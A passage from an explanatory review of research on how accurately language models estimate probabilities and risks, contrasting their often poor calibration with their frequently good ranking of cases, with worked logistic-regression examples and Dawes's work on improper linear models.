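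None of these scores measures how well a model ranks groups. In the earlier example of four groups, a model that ranked them perfectly scored zero, while using the population average for every group, which gives no ranking, scored 38. The study is good evidence that 2025 models stated inaccurate numbers for many groups, but it isn't evidence that they cannot rank those groups.

OpenEstimate, a benchmark by Renda and colleagues (2025), also tests only numerical estimates. Its 178 statistics come from job advertisements on Glassdoor, company records from PitchBook and a US health survey. Many are averages, such as the typical salary for a kind of job, and only some are rates. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama. Each model had to state a distribution, meaning a best guess and how likely other values were.

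Most models' average error was no smaller than the error of an estimate from five real cases, and some did significantly worse. The exchange rate varied a lot by subject, as the results for o4-mini show:

| Source | Model closer than 5 real cases | Model closer than 30 real cases | Model plus 5 cases closer than the 5 cases alone | Model plus 30 cases closer than the 30 cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
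| Job advertisements | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company records | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health survey | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

For health statistics, o4-mini's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates from a sample of five real people, but less accurate than those from a sample of thirty. For job salaries, they were usually less accurate than estimates from just five advertisements, probably because similar jobs pay similar salaries, so a few advertisements give a good average. Funding varies enormously between companies, which may be why o4-mini did no worse against samples of thirty companies than against samples of five.

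The two columns on the right are more encouraging. The researchers combined the model's distribution with the real cases, weighting each by its certainty, and compared the result with an estimate based on the cases and a flat starting assumption. With five cases, the estimate that used the model's distribution was closer to the truth about 70% of the time, but with thirty people from the health survey it had no advantage. A model's estimate is therefore most useful to someone who has a little data and cannot easily get more.

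All the model families tended to overestimate. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' distributions, where a well-calibrated model would have just a quarter. The models' distributions were also too narrow for questions about companies. The best models needed a range of three standard deviations either side of their estimate to capture 80% of the true values, while a well-calibrated normal distribution needs about 1.3.

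Renda and colleagues then tried to improve the estimates of GPT-4o and o4-mini by changing the temperature (how random the output is) or the reasoning effort, the general instructions, and the way the prompt asked for the distribution. None of these changes made much difference. It seems that users can't remove the errors by adjusting the settings, at least for these two models.

Group estimates still had large errors in November 2026. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* tested Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities, on selected Pew Research Center survey questions. For six questions about the whole population, Jev's estimates differed from the survey figures by 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points, and by 10.6 on average. For example, Jev estimated that 69.7% of people had a retirement account, while the survey figure was 56.4%.

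On one of those questions, Jev correctly estimated which group of men would have the lower share but overstated the difference. Men who say that traditional values describe them well are less likely than other men to think that men and women have similar abilities at work. The real shares were 56.3% and 78.0%, a difference of about 22 points, while Jev estimated 16.0% and 80.7%, a difference of about 65. On this question, giving the model information about people's values made its predictions worse than giving it only their sex.

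### Guessing the results of new medical studies

*BioStudyBench* (2026) includes a much larger test of direction and size. Li, Karim and Gensbigler were building a benchmark for research agents and wanted studies whose results a model could not guess, so they first tested how much a model could guess. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol one question about each of 2,131 biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026, after its training cutoff. Without data or tools, the model had to predict the direction of the effect, its size, and whether it would be statistically significant (too large to put down to chance).

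GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still matched the direction and significance of 83% of the 1,673 findings in which the paper reported an effect, and of 81% of those it reported not knowing.

The model's numbers were less accurate. Among the 1,313 papers with a suitable figure, its guess fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval 52% of the time. That share would be about 95% if the papers were free of bias and the model knew the true values. The 52% isn't directly comparable with the 83% for direction, because there are only a few possible directions, and whether a number falls inside an interval depends partly on the interval's width. Small studies have wide intervals, so a guess is more likely to fall inside them.

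A comparison within each column avoids that problem, and it shows that familiarity helped the model predict the direction of an effect much more than its size. For 317 papers the model was unsure whether it knew the finding, presumably because the topic was familiar. It matched the direction for 95% of those that reported an effect, 14 points more than for the papers it did not know. Its numerical guesses were inside the interval for 54%, only 3 points more.

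The gap also varied with the kind of data the papers used:

| Data source | Direction and significance matched | Number inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 83% | 52% |
| US health survey (NHANES) | 87% | 59% |
| Survey of older people in China (CHARLS) | 93% | 55% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC) | 90% | 48% |
| US cancer registries (SEER) | 83% | 60% |
| Genetic association studies | 62% | 36% |
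| Reports of drug side effects (FAERS) | 97% | 30% |

The last row has the widest gap, but it covers fewer than 30 papers. A wide gap still makes sense there, because researchers usually look into a side effect when someone already suspects the drug. That makes it easy to guess the direction, but not how many times more often the side effect appears in reports about that drug.

Some of the 83% may come from the questions themselves. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, wrote them after reading each paper's abstract, and its instructions banned result numbers and direction words such as "increase", "protective" and "risk factor". A question can still hint at the answer. Even a neutral one shows that someone thought the link worth studying, and one about vitamin D deficiency and depression also makes it fairly clear which way the researchers expected the effect to go. In a later screening step,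 a model had instructions to note "deficiency", "delay" and "elevated" as possible leaks, but not to reject the paper for them.

The model also strongly tended to predict an effect. It predicted a significant result for 80% of all the papers, and for 61% of those that found none. It correctly predicted only 16% of the null findings. The prompt contributed to this by instructing it not to answer "null" merely because it was unsure. The tendency had little effect on the model's overall success rate, because only 101 of the findings scored for direction were null. Including them lowers the rate from 83% to about 79%.

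Leaked results are a less likely explanation. The model did about equally well on papers from July (85%), August (82%) and September (83%), whereas leaks into its training data would probably have raised its score most on the earliest papers. Whatever hints the questions contained, the model still had to choose between "higher" and "lower". The screen is decent evidence that a 2026 model can predict the direction of many effects, including ones that nobody had published. It does not test whether the model can rank individual patients, which requires weighing many effects at once.

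### Tests in which the ordering is poor too

Ranking patients seems to be hardest when the prompt contains long series of measurements. *TRIAGE* (June 2026) tested language models on hospital records with measurements taken at irregular times, and scored both their rankings and their probabilities. Language models that had not been trained on such records ranked patients worse than all the other methods. On a measure of ranking that gives more credit for having few false alarms among the highest scores, GPT-5.1 was 7 points behind GRU-D, a neural network designed for this kind of data, on one dataset and 47 points behind on another. The probabilities were also poor; the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average ECE of 0.239.

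The usual pattern reverses for cancer survival. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (September 2026) tested both calibration and ranking, and found that leading models gave realistic survival estimates, though calibration varied between patient groups. But for every cancer type, in both sets of patients, the models ranked individuals less accurately than a conventional method trained on patient records. This is probably because many articles and textbooks give the average survival for each type of cancer, but telling apart two patients with the same cancer takes more detail than those averages contain.

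The survey simulations by da Silva and colleagues scored well on accuracy but badly on structure. This may be another case in which a model reproduces the average but not the differences.

A model's estimates can also be inconsistent with its own ordering. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts and estimate how much an AI system would help ransomware attackers. The prompt described the hardest test task the system could complete and stated that the system could also complete all the easier ones. A more capable system should never help attackers less, but for some parts of the attack Claude's estimates fell when the task got harder. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty.

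Murray and colleagues suggest three innocent explanations for the model's inconsistency. The model may have reacted to how relevant each task was to that part of the attack, or it may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than the researchers did. The people may also have been more consistent because they saw all the tasks together. Better judgment of difficulty wouldn't explain the inconsistency, though, because a system that can complete every task up to a certain point can do at least as much as one that stops earlier, even if the tasks are ranked wrongly.

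This study compared the model's estimates with those of nine human experts. Nobody knows the true risks, so the comparison can't show whether the estimates were right. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so there is less room to disagree about them.

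### Newer models

The best results come from a test that gave the models an unusual amount of information. In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz had models predict how often AI systems succeed at the tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks. They withheld one known result at a time and gave the models full information about the rest of the problem. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real success rates, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the five that did not reason at length before answering, was noticeably worse on one of the three benchmarks.

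Here, both the relative difficulty and the overall level were right. This is an exception, but it is little evidence of how a model would do on a question like the one from the woman with fatigue, where it has to supply the base rate from memory.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested recent models on questions closer to hers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared six models' predictions of people's life satisfaction with those people's answers in the World Values Survey. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their predictions varied much less than the real answers, but largely preserved the differences in spread between richer and poorer people. The researchers had switched off reasoning for at least three of the models and limited most of the six to very short answers, so the models may be able to do better.

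*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (November 2026) tested both abilities in four models, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek, by having them forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. All four ranked the trials better than a conventional tree-based model fitted to past trials, whichever way the researchers defined completion. Under one definition, 94.1% of the trials were completed, and none of the four models' raw probabilities had a better Brier score than a constant forecast. Under another, only Claude's did, with 0.099 against 0.106. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities using known outcomes, all four models beat the constant forecast under both definitions.

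Even the good ordering in that study was not entirely stable. The researchers collected the forecasts twice, the first time through an outside company's service. With the same facts in the prompt, DeepSeek's AUC on the newest trials was 0.686 in the first run and 0.781 in the second. Its probabilities for individual trials correlated at only 0.60 to 0.67 between the runs, so a user who asks once could get a different answer by asking again.

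It is hard to say how much the gap has narrowed since 2024, because these studies give different tasks to different models. The cybersecurity results show that recent models can give accurate numbers when the prompt contains enough information. The evidence for progress without such information is weak. In the income test of 2024, about half the models did worse than a constant forecast. In the trial forecasts of late 2026, three of the four did worse under one definition of completion and all four did worse under the other. The newer test is harder, because a constant forecast is difficult to beat when nearly every trial is completed. The same difficulty arises with most diseases, because few people get them in a given year, so the average rate may still be a better estimate of disease risk than the model's own number.

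## Why knowing the direction of each factor is not enough

Logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating risks, shows how the right order and the wrong numbers can come out of the same calculation. It builds up a person's log-odds from a base-rate term and a weight for each factor:

ln(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the person has a factor and 0 if not, or a measured amount such as age. Each weight b is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so its sign gives the factor's direction and its magnitude gives the effect size. The base-rate term b₀ sets the overall level and is, strictly, the log-odds for someone with none of the factors. If s is the sum, the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) gives the probability. A larger s always means a larger p.

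Suppose 5% of people with neither of two factors have some outcome, factor A has an odds ratio of 2 and factor B has an odds ratio of 3. An estimator might start from 20% instead of 5%, double both weights, or make both mistakes:

| Person | True risk | Wrong base rate | Doubled weights | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| A only | 10% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
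| B only | 14% | 43% | 32% | 69% |
| Both | 24% | 60% | 65% | 90% |

The four groups rank in the same order in every column, so all four sets of estimates have the same AUC. The wrong base rate adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and doubling the weights doubles the differences between people's log-odds, so neither changes the order. But the estimate for someone with both factors rises from 24% to as much as 90%.

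The ranking is guaranteed to stay correct only if the error is the same for everyone. A doctor who ranks the possible causes of one patient's fatigue needs a base rate for each disease, and overstating one of them can move that disease up the list. Uneven errors in the weights can also change the order. If an estimator gave factor A an odds ratio of 6 and kept factor B at 3, it would wrongly rank people with only A above people with only B, but it would still rank people with both factors first and people with neither last.

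### Crude weights often rank cases well

Imperfect weights damage a ranking less than one might expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence on formulas whose weights are not optimal, such as weights chosen by intuition or all set equal.

One of his examples concerns 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He used each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how their teachers would later rate them. When he fitted the weights to half of the students, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual ratings. Equal weights did better, at 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though he could compare those for only 23 students.

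Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried random weights. For each of five prediction tasks, they drew 10,000 sets of weights, fixing only the signs in advance. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Task | Human judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
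| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights with the right signs did at least as well as the judges on average, and equal weights did better still. The best possible weights have an unfair advantage because they come from the same data they predict. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 observations per factor before it beats equal weights on new cases.

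Sums that give different weights to the same factors are usually closely correlated. For example, if two factors X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

This works only if someone picks relevant factors and gets their signs right. The factors also have to be on a common scale, or a test score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4. A higher value of a given factor has to predict a change in the same direction whatever the other factors are, which Dawes calls a conditionally monotone relationship. The factors should not be negatively correlated with each other either. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the agreement between the two sums falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero.

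A language model that has learned the right signs could rank people well for the same reason. The 2024 income test by Cruz and colleagues fits this explanation. More education and longer hours usually go with higher pay, and most of the models ranked people well without any data on who earned what. The question about moving house seems to violate the monotone condition, because the facts mattered mainly in combination. On that question, the models ranked people little better than chance. But Cruz and colleagues did not design their tests to check this explanation, so the results are only suggestive.

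Dawes's evidence also can't show whether probabilities are accurate, because a correlation stays the same if someone adds 10 to every score or doubles them all. In 1978, Remus and Jenicke objected that wrong decisions have consequences that a correlation doesn't measure. Dawes replied that a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs only the best applicants, and that most social choices are of this kind. His reply is good where places are limited, but not where a decision depends on a cut-off. An equal-weight sum isn't on a probability scale, so nobody can tell what risk a score of 2 stands for without looking at outcomes.

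### What models can learn from text

Text is a good source for learning whether a factor raises or lowers a risk. "Smoking raises the risk of heart disease" is true in nearly every country and decade, and health writers repeat it constantly. A rate, however, is true only for a particular population, year and definition. There are also far more rates than directions. Five factors have only five directions, but if each factor has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, each with its own rate, and most of those rates have probably never been published.

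This explanation is plausible, but it rests on everyday experience of what people write, not on a count. If missing rates were the main problem, models should do worse as questions combine more traits. But Plečko and colleagues found no clear drop in scores from two to five traits, though they had few tasks at each number.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides better evidence that vague wording leads to wrong numbers. Potash gave seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, problems such as using an inspection log to work out the chance that a pump will fail. Some versions stated every probability as a number, while others used only words, such as "usually" or "rare as a cause". When the prompt gave numbers, the models' answers were off by an average of 0.09 in log-odds, or about 9% in the odds. When it used words, the average error was 0.69, or about a factor of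 two in the odds. For a true risk of 10%, an error of that size means answering about 18% or 5%. Part of this error is unavoidable, because "usually" has no exact meaning and a human reader would also have to guess. But most health writing describes risks this way.

Text is also a skewed sample of what happens. News reports cover plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), citing Gordon and Van Durme (2013), notes that this reporting bias gives unusual events a larger share of the written record than their frequency warrants. The bias affects ordinary facts too. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. Presumably yellow bananas are so ordinary that few people mention their color.

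Word frequencies in text would match event frequencies only if every text were a faithful report and people reported events as often as they happened. Wagner and Abend also mention that models favor "heads" even when the prompt specifies a fair coin.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested how far apart the two frequencies can be. They compared the probabilities that 35 models, all without instruction tuning, gave to pairs of sentences. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket by an explorer, which is odd but possible, or by a brake, which is impossible. On pairs like this, where the impossible sentence has the more closely related word, every model gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Models probably make this mistake because "brake" often appears near "car"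 and "explorer" doesn't.

The models may still contain better information than their word probabilities show. Lepori and colleagues examined models' internal activity as the models processed sentences about probable, improbable and impossible events. They averaged the difference in activity between pairs of sentences and used it to classify new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat the sentence probabilities. But sorting events into broad classes is a kind of ordering, so the study doesn't show that the models contain accurate rates.

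There is good evidence that word frequencies and event frequencies differ, but it is less clear how much of the error in a stated risk comes from that difference. Plečko and colleagues tried to remove the difference by training on text with the right frequencies. They drew 2,500 people from a drug-use survey and 2,500 from a telephone health survey and had a model write a short story about each person. If 30% of the sampled people in a group smoked, about 30% of the stories about that group described a smoker. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B further on these stories.

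The extra training helped little. When the researchers asked for probabilities about groups with a single trait, Llama improved on 6 of the 10 drug-use tasks and Mistral on 3. For groups with several traits, neither model improved on any task from either survey. This is evidence that skewed frequencies are not the whole explanation. But there were only 2,500 stories, so many groups with several traits had only a handful each. Both models are also small and old, so a large model trained on millions of such stories might learn more.

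Plečko and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the questions, so the models' partial success probably has a more general source. The researchers also considered whether training against bias makes models distort their answers about sex and race, which came up in 118 of the 169 tasks. Most models did slightly worse on those tasks, but they also did badly on the other 51.

### Combining factors that overlap

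Even someone who knows the base rate and every odds ratio can get the probability wrong. Suppose 5% of people with neither of two factors have a disease, and each factor on its own has an odds ratio of 3. The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. One factor raises them to 0.158, a probability of 14%. For someone with both factors, it is tempting to multiply twice:

0.053 × 3 × 3 = 0.474, which is a probability of 32%

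This is correct if the second factor multiplies the odds by 3 whether or not the person has the first. But factors often overlap. Obesity and a large waist, for instance, are partly the same thing, so having both is not like having two separate risks. If people with both factors have an odds ratio of 4 compared with people who have neither, the calculation is

0.053 × 4 = 0.211, which is a probability of 17%

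Either way, people with both factors rank above people with one, who rank above people with none, but the first answer is nearly double the second. In the logistic formula, the correction is an extra term of −0.81 that applies only to people with both factors. The error grows with the number of factors, and multiplying four of them as if they were separate would give 81%.

Published odds ratios can also overlap. If a study of obesity does not adjust for waist size, its odds ratio for obesity already includes some of the effect of a large waist. Multiplying it by the odds ratio for waist size then counts that part twice. To avoid this, a model would need information about which other factors each study adjusted for, and a sentence in a news article seldom includes it.

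*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* gives a real case in which the share of people with each of two debts did not determine the share with both. In the survey, 28.0% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the separate shares allowed any overlap from 0 to 40.6%. The answers of Jev, the commercial model in that study, implied 16.1%. The model understated the overlap, whereas the multiplication above overstates the combined risk.

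The same study also compared the strength of 13 associations between survey answers, including these four:

| Association | Odds ratio in the survey | Jev's odds ratio | Jev's log odds ratio divided by the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values, and seeing men and women as similar at work | 0.48 | 0.046 | 4.2 |
| Views on economic fairness and on corporate profits | 6.68 | 9.90 | 1.2 |
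| Views on economic fairness and on labor unions | 2.78 | 2.70 | 1.0 |
| Expectations for race relations and for public education | 7.50 | 2.58 | 0.5 |

Jev got all four directions right, but its effect sizes ranged from half to four times the real size on the log-odds scale. Such uneven errors can change a ranking, whereas stretching every effect by the same factor would not. Dawes's argument suggests that a ranking built from such weights could still be decent, but no single correction, such as halving every weight, would repair the probabilities. The researchers chose the questions and tested one model version, so we can't tell from these figures how common such errors are.

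### An audit of simulated depression scores

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) ran a larger test for the same kinds of error in mental health. Four low-cost models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) played patients filling in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight depression symptoms with a total score from 0 to 24. Keough described 120 kinds of people, combining race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and worded each description in two ways. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses. Keough instructed the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in the group described.

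Keough compared the averages with a US health survey from 2005 to 2018. The survey has no data on gender identity, so these comparisons leave out the simulated transgender patients.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
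| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |

The models' estimates were between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high for every group that Keough could compare, including men and women. This resembles a wrong base-rate term, except that the size of the error varies by group. The models put the income groups in the right order, but their gap between low and high income was 4.75 points, when the real gap is 2.02. They tripled the difference between low and middle income, but made the difference between middle and high income only about 1.4 times its real size.

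Part of the steep income gradient comes from the prompt, which described the low-income patients as enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Real low-income adults on Medicaid average 5.52 points. Using that average as the baseline lowers the inflation for the low-income group from 5.48 to 4.21 points and raises the real gap to high-income adults to about 3.3 points. The simulated gradient is still too steep, but by less than half.

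The models did not get all the directions right for race. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults. When Keough compared simulated patients who differed only in race, the Black patients scored 0.13 points lower on average. Two models shrank the gap to about 0.2 points, and the other two reversed it. The Hispanic–White gap of 0.24 points nearly disappeared, while Asian patients still scored lower, as Asian adults do in the survey. The gaps in the survey are small on a 24-point scale, and writers probably mention small differences least consistently.

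Keough also tested whether the effects of the four traits add up in the simulated scores and found that they do not. For instance, the difference between simulated transgender and cisgender patients was smaller at high incomes and larger at middle incomes than a sum of separate effects would predict. Correcting for one trait at a time would therefore miss some combinations by about 0.4 points, which is small next to an inflation of 4 points. The test can't show whether the models' departures from a simple sum are mistakes, because real effects may not add up either and no real data exist for these combinations.

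A symptom score can show whether a model has the directions and relative sizes of group differences right, but it is not a probability. In the simulation, 18.2% of responses reached 10 points, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of the 14,400 simulated patients reached 20 points, while about 1 in 170 real adults do. The average score was too high, and that alone would not have revealed that the models produced too few scores of 20 or more. Nobody asked the models how likely depression was, and their answers to that question could be more or less accurate than these scores.

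Some of the inflation may have other causes. The survey used interviewers, and people may report more symptoms on a form than to an interviewer. Depression has also become more common since 2018. The differences shrink by about a point when the comparison uses data from 2021 to 2023, when people filled in the questionnaire themselves, but none disappears.

### Using a base rate that the prompt states

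In the error called base-rate neglect, people judge a case by its particular evidence and ignore how common the outcome is. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and a positive test multiplies the odds of having it by 10. Someone who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A person who ignores the 1% and starts from even odds will answer 91%, but will still rank patients who test positive above those who test negative.

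Older models neglected base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. It also cites earlier work in which language models did better when the prompt gave counts, such as 10 out of 1,000, as people do.

Evidence on newer models is mixed and doesn't show that they generally neglect base rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models used stated base rates quite accurately when asked to reason. The same models then judged a person who drew the same kind of conclusion to be incompetent and immoral, which is the hypocrisy in the title.

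*Represented but misread* (2026) measured how much a stated base rate shifted models' log-odds when they judged whether texts came from an AI. Before instruction tuning, the shift was too small. With one wording, it was 0.16 for Gemma 3 4B and 1.35 for OLMo 2, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and 3.9. After instruction tuning, both models overreacted to the base rate, shifting by more than the study's benchmark. They also reacted more strongly to the texts themselves, so some of this change was a general drift toward extreme probabilities.

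In all these tests the prompt contained the base rate. The woman with fatigue did not supply one, so a model that handles stated base rates perfectly could still start from the wrong base rate for her.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Another possible source of error is inconsistency between a model's probabilities. For any two events A and B, the chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A" must equal the chance of "A or B". If someone puts the chance of rain at 40%, of cold without rain at 30%, and of rain or cold at 60%, we can tell without any weather data that at least one of these numbers is wrong, because the first two add up to 70%.

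Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used eight such rules to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked for each probability in a separate prompt, using 24 pairs of events such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. All four models broke the rules in the same pattern as people. In the rain example, the probabilities of the separate parts tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole. Larger models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

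Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people in one psychological theory, pull every estimate toward 50%. In this theory a person imagines N cases and mixes the result with a starting assumption of strength β. If θ is the underlying estimate, the average answer is

answer = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 2% becomes 10%, 5% becomes 12.5% and 90% becomes 83%, while 50% stays the same. This would also overstate rare risks without changing their order. But Zhu and Griffiths call the link to language models a conjecture, and a rival theory based on random noise fitted their data about as well. A pull toward 50% also can't explain estimates that are too extreme, like Jev's answers about men with traditional values.

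Recent models are more consistent, though not all of them equally. Potash tested a rule called the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, is careful with probability 0.258 and careless with probability 0.742. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and checked whether the model's answers were consistent with each other.

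The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 departed from the rule by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The answers from each of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and the contradictions remained when Potash reworded the questions. Jev's answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers in the survey study used them to build simulated people, swapping the order of the questions about the car loan and the credit-card debt changed the answers of 8.8% of the simulated population.

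Contradictions are a useful warning sign, since within every model Potash tested, the least consistent answers also tended to be the least accurate. But probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other and still all be too high. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers disagreed with each other by an average of 0.08 in log-odds and with the truth by 0.34, so its odds were typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

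## How the way of asking changes the number

The same model can give quite different probabilities for the same person, depending on whether researchers read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or have it write a number. Small changes in wording can move either result. A wrong base rate or effect size would distort the estimate however researchers asked for it.

### One question, two readouts

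In the 2024 census test by Cruz and colleagues, the multiple-choice question was about a person's total income over the past 12 months, with the options "A: Below $50,000" and "B: Above $50,000". Suppose the higher income gets 80% of the combined weight on the two letters, but only 60% after the researchers swap the options. The model's estimate is then the average, 70%.

For the written number, the researchers asked for the probability that the person's yearly income was above $50,000. They began the answer with "0." and then twice took the most likely number token. If a model gave a probability of 0.40 to 6 as the first digit and 0.38 to 8, its answer might be 0.65, and the 8 would not affect the result.

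The probabilities a model gives to "A" and "B" depend partly on whether it favors a certain letter, position or word, and on how strongly its training pushes it to settle on one answer. Asking the model to write a number avoids the choice between options, but the number it writes reflects people's habits in writing numbers.

### Instruction tuning pushes choices toward 0 and 1

Cruz and colleagues tested eight models before and after instruction tuning, and the tuned versions gave much more extreme multiple-choice scores. To measure this, they took the average probability a model gave whichever answer it favored and subtracted the share of people for whom that answer was right. A positive result means overconfidence.

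Before tuning, Llama 3 70B favored the right answer for 70% of people, with an average confidence of about 63%. After tuning, it was right for 69%, with an average confidence of about 91%. Its average confidence minus its accuracy therefore went from −0.07 to +0.22. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, was 0.86 both times.

Multiplying everyone's log-odds by the same number greater than one would have this effect, like doubling the weights in the earlier example. If a model multiplies them by four, 60% becomes 84% and 70% becomes 97%.

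The tuned models gave extreme scores even when the prompt contained very little information. When the prompt included between two and ten facts about each person, the standard deviation of Mixtral 8x7B's scores was 0.02 to 0.06 before tuning and 0.16 to 0.41 after it. Both versions were less confident when they had fewer facts. The untuned models were also poorly calibrated, since their scores bunched around 50%, but ECE was higher after tuning in six of the eight pairs.

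Wagner and Abend's example of a coin for which the best prediction is always "heads" suggests a reason. Training that rewards right answers would push all the probability onto the likelier answer, which would make the model's probabilities less useful as estimates of how likely each answer is. The census results fit this explanation but don't test it.

Asking for a written number improved calibration for most of the tuned models but slightly worsened their ranking. ECE fell for eight of the nine, with a median improvement of 0.09. AUC also fell for eight of the nine, but the median loss was only 0.02. The effects varied widely between models. Llama 3 70B's ECE fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, Yi 34B's rose, and Gemma 2B's AUC dropped from 0.73 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Among the eight untuned models, five became better calibrated and three became worse.

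When a model reasons before answering, its token probabilities can become almost useless. *TRIAGE* tested this in 2026 by having models predict which of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When gpt-oss-120b answered immediately, its confidence in its prediction ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, its lowest confidence for any patient was 99.98%. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with a conclusion, such as that the patient was likely to die, so the model only had to repeat it in the answer token. The same happened in 44% of cases with Qwen3-14B.

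Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling many answers and counting how often the model predicts death. But in the same study, the count needed about 30 answers per patient to rank patients better than a single written probability did.

### Neither readout is always better

Token probabilities tend to rank cases a little better than stated probabilities do, as long as the model has not reasoned first. *TRIAGE* cites a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that found this in six open models on five medical datasets. The gap was larger for smaller models and for datasets in which one outcome was much rarer than the other.

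The evidence on calibration is less consistent. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. In African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probabilities in both English and the African languages. These figures concern confidence in an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates of risk.

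*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons of ways to measure a model's confidence, each with a different result. In one, stated confidence was better calibrated. In another, token probabilities worked better for less common questions, and in the third, agreement among repeated answers worked best. The paper also shows that which method comes out best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

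### Word identity and word order

The probability of drawing a red marble is easy to calculate, unlike the probability that a particular person has a high income. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models unfinished sentences about someone reaching blindly into a bag of marbles. One bag held 98 blue and 99 red marbles, so the probability assigned to "red" should have been just over 50%, but GPT-4o assigned it 99.7%.

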